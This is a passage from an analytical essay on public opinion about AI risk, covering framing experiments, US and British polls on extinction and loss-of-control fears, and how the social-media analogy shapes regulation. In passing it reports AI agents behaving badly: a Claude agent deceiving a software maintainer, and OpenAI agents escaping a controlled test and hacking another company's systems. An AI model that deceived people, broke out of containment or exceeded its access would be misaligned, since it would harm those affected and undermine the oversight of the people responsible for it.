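|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) One would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. It may also mean that newcomers could not yet see their weak points. The result for experts is hardly evidence, since it rests on two people who lowered their estimates.

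These figures can't be generalized to the public. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with the same statement. Only half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys, and those whom Soares annoyed or bored may have been less likely to stay for the second. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Participants may also have given higher numbers to be polite, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares, whose talk the survey evaluated, is also one of the paper's two authors.

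One advantage of the event over most of the experiments is that its audience heard objections. Evidently, some people interested in the subject can become more worried after hearing both the case for catastrophe and replies to it.

### Picturing a feed instead of a chatbot

If thinking of AI as another Facebook makes people less afraid of losing control, people who have just read about feeds should be less afraid than people who have just read about chatbots. The experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closest to testing this, although they designed it to study wording. After reading, the recommender groups scored about 2.5 on fear of losing control and the language model groups about 2.8, a gap of nearly 0.4 points before rounding. This gap is almost twice the one between the language model groups and the people who read warnings of catastrophe.

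Hou and colleagues did not test whether the gap between the two technologies was statistically significant, but judging by the spread of answers inferred from their other tests, it is much too large to be due to chance. The gap suggests that the kind of AI people have in mind affects how dangerous they think AI in general might become.

Part of the gap could have another explanation. One of the language model articles was about how little anyone understands these models, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways "not fully understood by anyone". People who had read that article had already been told much the same thing. For this to explain the whole gap, the groups would have had to differ by more than a full point on that one statement. The experiment also had no group that read no articles, so we can't tell whether the recommender articles calmed people or the language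 model articles alarmed them.

The recommender articles were also a poor stand-in for Facebook. Two came from NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run AI, and they explained how good recommendations help companies sell films and other products. They mentioned social media feeds but did not dwell on polarisation, teenagers' mental health or Cambridge Analytica. Readers came away seeing AI as a clever sales tool. Someone who associates AI with a careless company that harms children might react quite differently.

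A second piece of evidence about mundane descriptions of AI comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how advocates should talk about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In the institute's focus groups and interviews, some people began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that people can control.

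The samples behind this were modest. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 36 people took part in the focus groups in August 2023, and 250 in an earlier survey. Each survey respondent read one of five similar definitions, and 21 percent said it had changed their understanding of AI. Two of the definitions reduced talk of AI as sentient. But the survey had no control group without a definition, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

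The institute regards less fear of a takeover as an improvement because it wants people to think about biased data and the communities that AI harms. Its advice may well achieve that, but the definition doesn't answer the argument for worrying about unfriendly AI. The machine in Yudkowsky's example needs no awareness to do harm, and the Claude agent that deceived a software maintainer may have had none either. If people feared a takeover only because they thought AI was conscious, the definition removed that bad reason without mentioning the better one.

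FrameWorks Institute also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. In one, some people read that AI already filters spam, warns of bank fraud and recommends films and songs, which is close to telling them that AI is like a social media feed. FrameWorks then asked participants about bias, regulation and topics such as whether AI can feel emotions, but not about whether people might lose control of AI.

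In its interviews and surveys, the institute compared AI to about ten things, including an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score, a rigged game and an echo, but never to social media. Cheng and colleagues collected thousands of comparisons that people had thought of themselves, and did not assign any at random. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers told some people that AI is like social media and then measured their fear of losing control.

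Such an experiment would need a separate text for each meaning of the comparison: similar companies, similar harms and the shared problem with proxies. Texts about companies or harms might well make readers less concerned about losing control by shifting their attention to greedy executives or children's screen time. A text about proxies could raise that concern if readers applied the problem with feeds to AI agents. An average over all three texts might show no effect because these opposite effects could cancel out.

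### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many critics of alarming coverage worry mainly that it makes people focus on the wrong risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 called existential risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of the risks AI already poses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated. It said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

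The argument is that attention is limited, so a parliament that holds hearings on superintelligence has less time for a welfare office that wrongly cuts off payments. Newspapers seldom quote the people whose payments stop, and catastrophe makes a better story. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but are not necessarily "where the greatest risk lies". Some critics add that the story suits technology companies because it distracts from harm their products are already doing.

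Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each saw five headlines with opening lines, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*. One group read only about existential risk, another about immediate harms, and the third about benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines.

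The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines raised concern about immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though this concern should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points, which could be chance given how many things the researchers tested.

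One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not reappear when they asked the question again in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even people who had just read five headlines about catastrophe.

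This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that readers who hear about one danger forget the other. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

But the critics were mostly talking about institutions. A participant can rate every danger as serious, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments could not show what editors leave out, which bills run out of time, or whether companies gain from talk of catastrophe.

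The reverse question, whether constant stories about privacy and misinformation make people less worried about losing control of AI, matters more for the comparison with Facebook. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but their analysis concentrates on the effects of the existential headlines. Their published data may already contain the answer.

Some campaigners who want people to take existential risk seriously think they should talk about more immediate harms instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did find such near-term harms more believable. But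 people who join a campaign over teenagers' mental health may not later support rules against dangerous agents, because the two problems have different remedies.

### What one sitting can measure

Almost all these experiments measured opinion within minutes of a single reading. A shift of 0.4 points on a five-point scale could disappear by the next morning, or it could grow if the same person reads a similar article every week. Researchers would have to question people again weeks later to find out. Of the work described here, only the survey by Brewer and colleagues did so, and it was not an experiment.

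The participants were also unusual readers. Hou and colleagues paid theirs $16.50 and tested them on the text, so they read seven pages with care, while someone scrolling through a phone may see only the headline. Hou's participants had a median age of 37, and three-quarters used AI at least occasionally. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited through Prolific, where people take many surveys and may guess what a researcher hopes to find. Bingaman and colleagues used a nationally representative sample, but they collected it in March 2020, when few Americans had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

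Most participants also saw only one side of the argument. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads a warning from Hinton will probably come across a reply before long. Bingaman and colleagues gave one group both messages, and its support for AI was between that of the groups that read only one, though not reliably different from either. If that is typical, one-sided experiments overstate how much a frightening article affects someone who also reads opposing views.

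However, by 2026 most participants must already have read or heard that AI might be dangerous. Another warning may add little, for the same reason that Soares hardly moved the people who knew his argument. Years of coverage could therefore have a large effect even if one more article has a small one.

Experiments of this kind also cannot test agenda-setting, because the researchers make everyone pay attention to AI. A fairer test would change what people see in ordinary life for several weeks, as Gauthier and colleagues did with feeds on X. Researchers could add reports about rogue agents to some people's feeds and reports about chatbots and privacy to others', then ask both groups, without mentioning AI first, what they think are the most important problems facing the country.

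## How worried the public is about AI escaping human control

In 2025 and 2026 polls, between about a quarter and three-quarters of Americans seem to fear that AI could destroy humanity, depending on the question. Many say they are worried when pollsters name that threat and ask how worried they are. The threat looks much less pressing when pollsters ask which of two dangers is worse, let people describe their worries in their own words, or ask what the government should do first. Crime, lost jobs and the loss of ordinary human skills then tend to rank above it.

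### Naming the danger

Several of the polls followed alarming news in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

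On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were "very" concerned and 35 percent were "somewhat" concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The news site Politico polled more than 2,000 adults the same month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were "almost certain" of it. Another 22 percent thought the risk very small or non-existent. Landymore's headline word, "terrified", is too strong for these results, since a person can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified of it. Only 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, so Paul Krugman's suspicion of the companies' motives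 seems to be a minority view.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question comes closer to measuring concern about unfriendly AI than the others because it is about AI acting on its own, although "harm people" could mean anything from a car crash to human extinction.

Other polls give much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The magazine The Argument ran that poll between 29 May and 3 June. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43 percent of 1,112 adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.

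| Poll | What people were responding to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

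Fewer people agree as the statements get stronger. Almost anything powerful "could potentially threaten" survival without ending it, so that statement is easier to accept than the claim that AI "will cause the end." People can also be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 15 percent has good reason to be very concerned but should still say that extinction is unlikely, and so would be counted in Quinnipiac's 73 percent but not in The Argument's 27 percent.

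September's news may also explain some of the gap, since the two lower figures are older. But the news had not made people more negative about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

### Misuse or misalignment

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents, still a large share for a danger that almost nobody has seen. Two percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent gave no opinion. These answers are the most direct evidence of how Americans weigh misuse against misalignment.

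The two Quinnipiac results together show that some of the 73 percent concerned about human survival worry more about human users than about rogue AI. People who chose agents, saw no danger or had no opinion make up only 47 percent of the public. Even if all of them were concerned about survival, at least another 26 percent of the public must be concerned about it and have chosen human users. Some of them may imagine a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help, or a government that puts AI in charge of its missiles. "Future AI systems could threaten human survival" covers those cases as well as a machine that no one can switch off.

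The answer "used by humans" is just as broad, because the humans could be swindlers, a foreign army or the AI companies themselves. Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Harm like that of a social media feed fits neither answer, but someone who sees AI as another Facebook and blames Mark Zuckerberg for Facebook's harms would probably choose "humans".

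Voters also lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control when asked which worries them more, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Their biggest worry about AI is whether they can trust and rely on the models, followed by lost jobs. "Control" in the title refers mainly to workers having a say over their careers and businesses owning their data, which is not what safety researchers mean by the word. A company could give workers and businesses all of that and still build a system it could not stop.

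### Rankings and people's own words

In July 2026 Third Way, a centrist think tank, and the polling firm GBAO asked 1,000 registered voters about a long list of concerns. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the top concern was children and teenagers falling victim to online predators, ahead of the rising cost of living, with online scams against the elderly just behind that. Voters were more concerned about their personal data falling into the wrong hands than about terrorism or climate change. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of the list, and China overtaking the United States economically ranked last.

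Whittaker concludes that voters care about immediate, practical risks more than "abstract threats". The ranking supports this, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control than it seems. The item on the list was the pace of AI development, which is not itself a harm. Fast development is frightening only to someone who believes it leads to dangerous machines, whereas the danger of a predator is obvious. Third Way also asked about technology in general, including social media and data centres, so voters may have ranked predators first without thinking of AI.

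YouGov's June 2025 survey makes a fairer comparison, because it asked about several effects of AI on the same scale. These are the percentages who were *very* concerned:

| Possible effect of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63 |
| People depending more on technology | 50 |
| Less human creativity and drive | 49 |
| Less face-to-face contact | 46 |
| The end of the human race | 16 |

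Extinction ranks last by a wide margin. It is also the only item on the list that had not begun to happen, and people can reasonably worry more about things they have already seen. The table doesn't show how they would rank a less extreme loss of control, such as agents that break into computers and resist attempts to stop them.

In 2025 Pew Research Center asked Americans who were concerned about AI's risks to describe the main ones in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27 percent, was that AI would erode people's abilities and their connections with one another. In the same research, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50 percent expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. These people fear that AI will take over homework, friendship and thinking for oneself, and that it will weaken its users even while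 doing what they ask.

People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, which is not always what they would call most serious after thinking about it. Open questions are useful because the pollster does not suggest an answer. The Quinnipiac question brought up human survival, and perhaps few respondents would have mentioned it otherwise.

### How the same person can give both answers

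In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that exactly 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue. This breakdown rules out the conclusion that one group of Americans fears extinction and another fears scams.

That leaves about 2 percent who both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. Roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, and rounding alone could explain the difference. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter considers it a top political issue.

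"Don't care", the phrase in Jain's title, is one explanation, but there are more charitable ones. A voter with only two choices may need to use them on rent and medical bills, but can call ten different dangers likely. Some people may also say "likely" because they dislike AI in general, not because they have considered the odds. Others may believe the danger is likely but see nothing that they or a politician could do about it, whereas a parent who worries about predators can check a child's phone.

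Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI has already affected most. He compares this with the abortion debate, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority. Waiting for a crisis might be good enough for job losses, which happen one industry at a time, but it would be a poor way to deal with an AI takeover, because afterward there might be nobody left in a position to respond.

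People can rank a concern low and still support action on it. In Third Way's poll, 84 percent supported safety standards for the most powerful AI models, and 83 percent supported standards for children's chatbots. Fewer people strongly supported standards for powerful models (58 percent) than for children's chatbots (70 percent). Protection for victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI content had the most strong support, at 74 percent.

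Support is similarly broad when a question mentions human control. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the vast majority of adults called it highly important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Groves, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The vast majority also thought it highly important to protect American workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so the poll doesn't show which they would prioritise.

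### What has changed since 2021

Pollsters word their questions so differently that only repeated questions can show a trend. Between late 2025 and October 2026, for example, three polls asked whether AI was moving too fast. Six in ten registered voters told Fox News that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 71 percent of Americans thought its *development* was too fast, according to TechRadar. The Associated Press and NORC put the figure at 64 percent (Scripps News, 2026). Comparing these results by date could suggest a rise or fall in alarm that might only reflect differences between pollsters.

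Pew has repeated one question since 2021: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, took place from 22 to 28 June 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
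|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Pew changed its wording once. In 2021, it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after explaining what they do (Pew Research Center, 2026). It also began to interview some people by telephone after June 2024, having previously surveyed everyone online. Neither change can explain the jump from 38 to 52 percent, because the wording and the method stayed the same between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the jump happened. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022.

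The total has hardly changed since then, but only because concern rose in some age groups and fell in others. It rose by 16 points among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026, and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026. Jobs are a likely reason for the rise among the young, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years grew from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Pew's question asks about daily life and does not mention control, so the answers cannot show whether fear of losing control of AI has grown. Pew also asked it before the September news.

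YouGov has asked directly about extinction: how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". These are the shares of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned:

| Date | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

YouGov's first poll was large enough to make its 46 percent figure very precise, and the November 2023 result was close to it. The drop to 36 percent in late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, is too big to be chance. The recovery by June 2025 is less certain, because samples of about 1,100 can easily differ by several points. But Gallup found a similar dip in the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good, which was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

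One explanation for the dip is that concern follows the news. YouGov's first poll came within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, when warnings were new and prominent. That would explain why worry about extinction was as high in the spring of 2023, when the best chatbots often failed at simple arithmetic, as it was two years later, when systems were more capable. Nobody has tested this by comparing the polls with a count of articles, as McCombs and Shaw would have done.

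YouGov asked a similar question in early 2026, but about "a technology" instead of AI. Forty-one percent of 2,177 people were concerned. That figure does not belong in the table because some of those people were probably thinking of nuclear weapons.

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Opinion of AI in general has also shifted along party lines. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" (YouGov,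 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Partisanship is a more likely cause of this split than news coverage. Between 2022 and 2024, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones. People also tend to worry less while their own party is in power, and Republicans held the White House from January 2025. If partisanship is the cause, part of the rise among liberals is distrust of the people in charge of AI rather than a new belief that AI can't be controlled. The split is smaller on some questions. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, and equal shares of both groups were almost certain of it.

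Polls disagree about how worried Americans are about AI in general. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the share who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that half were worried, and that the share who said they were angry had risen from 19 to 30 percent since late 2024. People are usually angry when they have someone to blame, so anger fits a story about a greedy company better than one about a machine that nobody understands.

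### Britain

The British evidence looks much like the American. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The following month, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that people were especially worried about privacy and trust, but that half of them still used AI every week. After Cambridge Analytica, many Facebook users likewise complained about the company's handling of their data but kept their accounts.

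YouGov also used an AI system to interview people in Britain about AI and sort their answers by topic. Thirty-two percent raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud, scams, deepfakes and abusive content, and 26 percent raised ethics, fairness and effects on society. One man over 55 linked the subject to social media himself: "Manipulation of social media and news is getting very sophisticated." He expected it all to "end in chaos", which shows that people can expect disaster without imagining that AI will escape human control.

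About 9 percent of British adults named AI in an earlier survey that asked them to list, without suggested answers, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Roughly as many named natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 percent and pandemics with 37 percent.

### Beside the familiar worries or in their place

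Many leading worries about AI are also complaints about social media. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63 percent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13 percent thought it helped. Deepfakes are a new way to spread falsehoods, and people have said for years that phones make them dependent and keep them from meeting face to face. Counting the online predators that Third Way cites would strengthen the resemblance, but they are at least as much a social media problem as an AI problem.

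Other worries about AI do not match the public's complaints about Facebook. In the Fox News poll, 56 percent of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, nearly as many as thought it hurt privacy, and 71 percent of Americans now tell Pew that AI will mean fewer jobs. The fear of losing creativity and skill only partly resembles complaints about social media. Critics say that feeds distract people from thinking, whereas a chatbot can do the thinking for them. The public has kept the complaints about Facebook that apply to AI and added several that come from what chatbots do.

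YouGov's surveys show no sign that these everyday worries crowd out the fear of losing control. Between March and June 2025, concern about the end of the human race rose by 6 points, and the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence, creativity and face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. These changes are small for samples of this size, and they all come from the same respondents, so they don't count as five separate confirmations. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no trade-off either.

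Differences between the parties also suggest that worry about catastrophe comes with other worries rather than replacing them. In early 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end humanity. Democrats were also more concerned about technology's effects on discrimination, inequality and the environment. This makes it hard to tell how much of the worry about catastrophe is a specific fear of AI escaping control and how much is a general feeling that technology is going badly, as many people already felt about Facebook.

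## How the social media comparison shapes demands for regulation

Politicians who want rules for AI often argue that government waited too long to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. The argument is mainly about timing, so people can accept it whatever they think AI is. But people who remember social media's problems also remember particular harms and remedies, and may ask for the same remedies for AI.

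### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", and that the result was online predators and toxic content that exploited children. He wanted Congress to act on AI before its risks became real. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reports that Senator Cory Booker made a similar complaint.

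Blumenthal wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also suggested safety scorecards, bans on some extreme uses, and liability for harm. He named Section 230 as a past mistake, referring to the part of a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

Others at the hearing described AI differently. The Republican Josh Hawley asked whether it would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Christina Montgomery of IBM called it "just a tool" and wanted rules for particular uses rather than for the technology itself. Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the proposal that least resembled the debate about social media, suggesting that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability.

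That September, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint framework, which Blumenthal called a blueprint for legislation (Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). It would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230 and required developers of the most powerful models to obtain licences. The two senators, who regretted the failure to regulate social media, were proposing stricter rules for AI than Congress had ever seriously considered for Facebook. The framework did not become law.

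### How an analogy steers law

Matthijs Maas's review of 55 analogies, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), describes five stages at which a comparison can influence what happens to a technology. It can attract inventors and investors, as the phrase "computer on wheels" did for electric cars. It can affect which researchers study the technology, which of its effects reach the political agenda, and which remedies officials consider. It can also affect court rulings, because judges often decide a new case by likening it to an old one.

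One of his examples from internet policy is that people use different words for the same data, such as records of what someone did on Facebook. If data is "oil", it belongs to whoever extracts it, and nobody asks how they got it. If it is "sunlight", everyone should share it, and privacy matters less. Calling it a "public utility" suggests public investment and new institutions to manage it, while calling it "labour" implies rights for the people who produce it.

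Whether Section 230 protects an AI company may depend on what a court compares its chatbot to. When a chatbot produces a damaging falsehood, the company may have some protection if the court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but may have to pay if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) reports that legal experts largely expect Section 230 not to protect language models. The comparison with social media could mislead a judge here, because a feed mostly shows what other people wrote.

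However, analogies have limited power. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups still preferred tougher policing. Social media is not among his 55 analogies, perhaps because politicians mention it more to recall their own failure with it than to describe AI.

### The lessons people draw

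The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the broadest case for the comparison. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, argue that AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society:

- **Advertising.** Users may be unable to tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because the manufacturer paid.
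- **Surveillance.** A personal assistant works best if it knows everything about its owner, which also makes its records valuable to advertisers.
- **Virality.** AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce and spread. In 2023 researchers found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that seemed to be using ChatGPT.
- **Lock-in.** People will hesitate to leave an assistant that has learned their habits, as they hesitate to leave Facebook while their friends are there.
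- **Monopoly.** A few firms become dominant and then exploit their customers.

They warned about advertising before ChatGPT carried any. Their remedies include limits on where companies may use AI, disclosure of training data and of models in development, and restrictions on advertising. They also want stronger competition law, a right for users to take their data elsewhere, and AI systems built by the government.

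*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the features of the two technologies. Both are opaque, track and adapt to their users, and control which content people see. But a chatbot usually stops after one answer, whereas a social media feed never ends. Users can also see when Facebook deletes a post, but may not notice when a developer has trained a model to avoid a subject.

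She concludes that the differences are mostly of degree, and her 2025 paper *Position*, for the machine learning conference ICML, makes four recommendations. Companies should counter political bias and the suspicion of it, for example through independent oversight boards. They should invest in safety staff and deal with specific concerns such as young people's wellbeing and elections. They should also support social science research and pay more attention to users outside the United States. Her most practical lesson is that AI companies should offer outside researchers lasting access, permission to publish and legal protection, because researchers' access to Facebook's and TikTok's data has been patchy.

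Carozza and Nossel sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions. They suggest that AI companies have far to go, noting that Meta publishes about 80 pages of rules for posts on its social networks but just over three for the use of its AI. They want users to be able to object to a chatbot's false or harmful statements and, in severe cases, to reach a human being. Like Appel, who has worked on two research projects with Meta, they know the company's methods from experience and may be inclined to think well of them.

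### The case against the supposed lessons

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, rejects the argument that regulating AI early would avoid the mistakes made with social media in *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025). It doubts that early rules would have improved the online world, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Some wanted platforms to delete more posts, and others wanted them to delete fewer. Even people who share a goal can disagree about how to reach it. Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law because its members cannot agree on whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state law, and whether companies must ask for consent in advance.

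ITIF also argues that rules can backfire. It says that a law against online sex trafficking can endanger sex workers, that age checks threaten everyone's privacy, and that platforms facing more liability would remove more speech. Legislators still can't agree on how to regulate social media, and ITIF doubts they could have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew much less. It adds that premature rules for AI would help China and delay benefits in medicine and education.

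The experiments on feeds give this objection some support. Their effects on politics were mostly small, so an early law against polarisation might have targeted the wrong cause. Facebook's well-meant change in 2018 may also have backfired.

But ITIF also writes that Congress should have passed a national privacy law "years ago", conceding that the government was too slow on one important subject. It recommends identifying specific harms that the market handles badly and regulating those. That makes sense for harms that develop slowly and can be reversed, such as misleading advertisements, but not for an AI takeover. Neither ITIF's essay nor the one by Schneier and Sanders discusses that danger.

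### Remedies the comparison leaves out

People who compare AI to social media readily think of age limits, standards for children's chatbots, liability, data protection and transparency. Legislators have already debated versions of all of these for social media, so they can draw on existing drafts and experienced campaigners. Some of these tools should transfer well to AI. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, finds that age restrictions and procedures for removing harmful content could apply to companion chatbots, although enforcement depends on the available technology. Lawsuits and competition law may help against addictive design. Companion chatbots are the closest thing in AI to a social network, yet Wu concludes that the social power their makers accumulate needs new solutions.

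The comparison with social media less readily brings to mind testing before release. Blumenthal did ask for tests, but people discovered most of the harms of social media only after millions had used it, and nobody criticizes Facebook for not testing whether its feed could deceive its engineers. The comparison is even less likely to suggest limits on development, because a social media feed harms nobody until it has users. AI systems can be dangerous before release; OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test in the summer of 2026.

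Social media offers a model of international cooperation in the Christchurch Call, under which governments and companies work together to remove terrorist content. Appel mentions a proposal to govern AI in the same way. But an agreement limiting how powerful an AI system anyone may build would be quite different from one about removing content.

Some remedies meant to keep AI from becoming another Facebook might make loss of control more likely. Schneier and Sanders want more competition and welcome freely available AI models, because both weaken monopolies. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who also begin with the comparison to social media, think the race between companies is the main problem, and more competitors would make it harder for companies to slow down together. A company also cannot recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it. Someone who worries about both monopoly and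 unfriendly AI would have to decide which risk is greater.

### The fight over state laws

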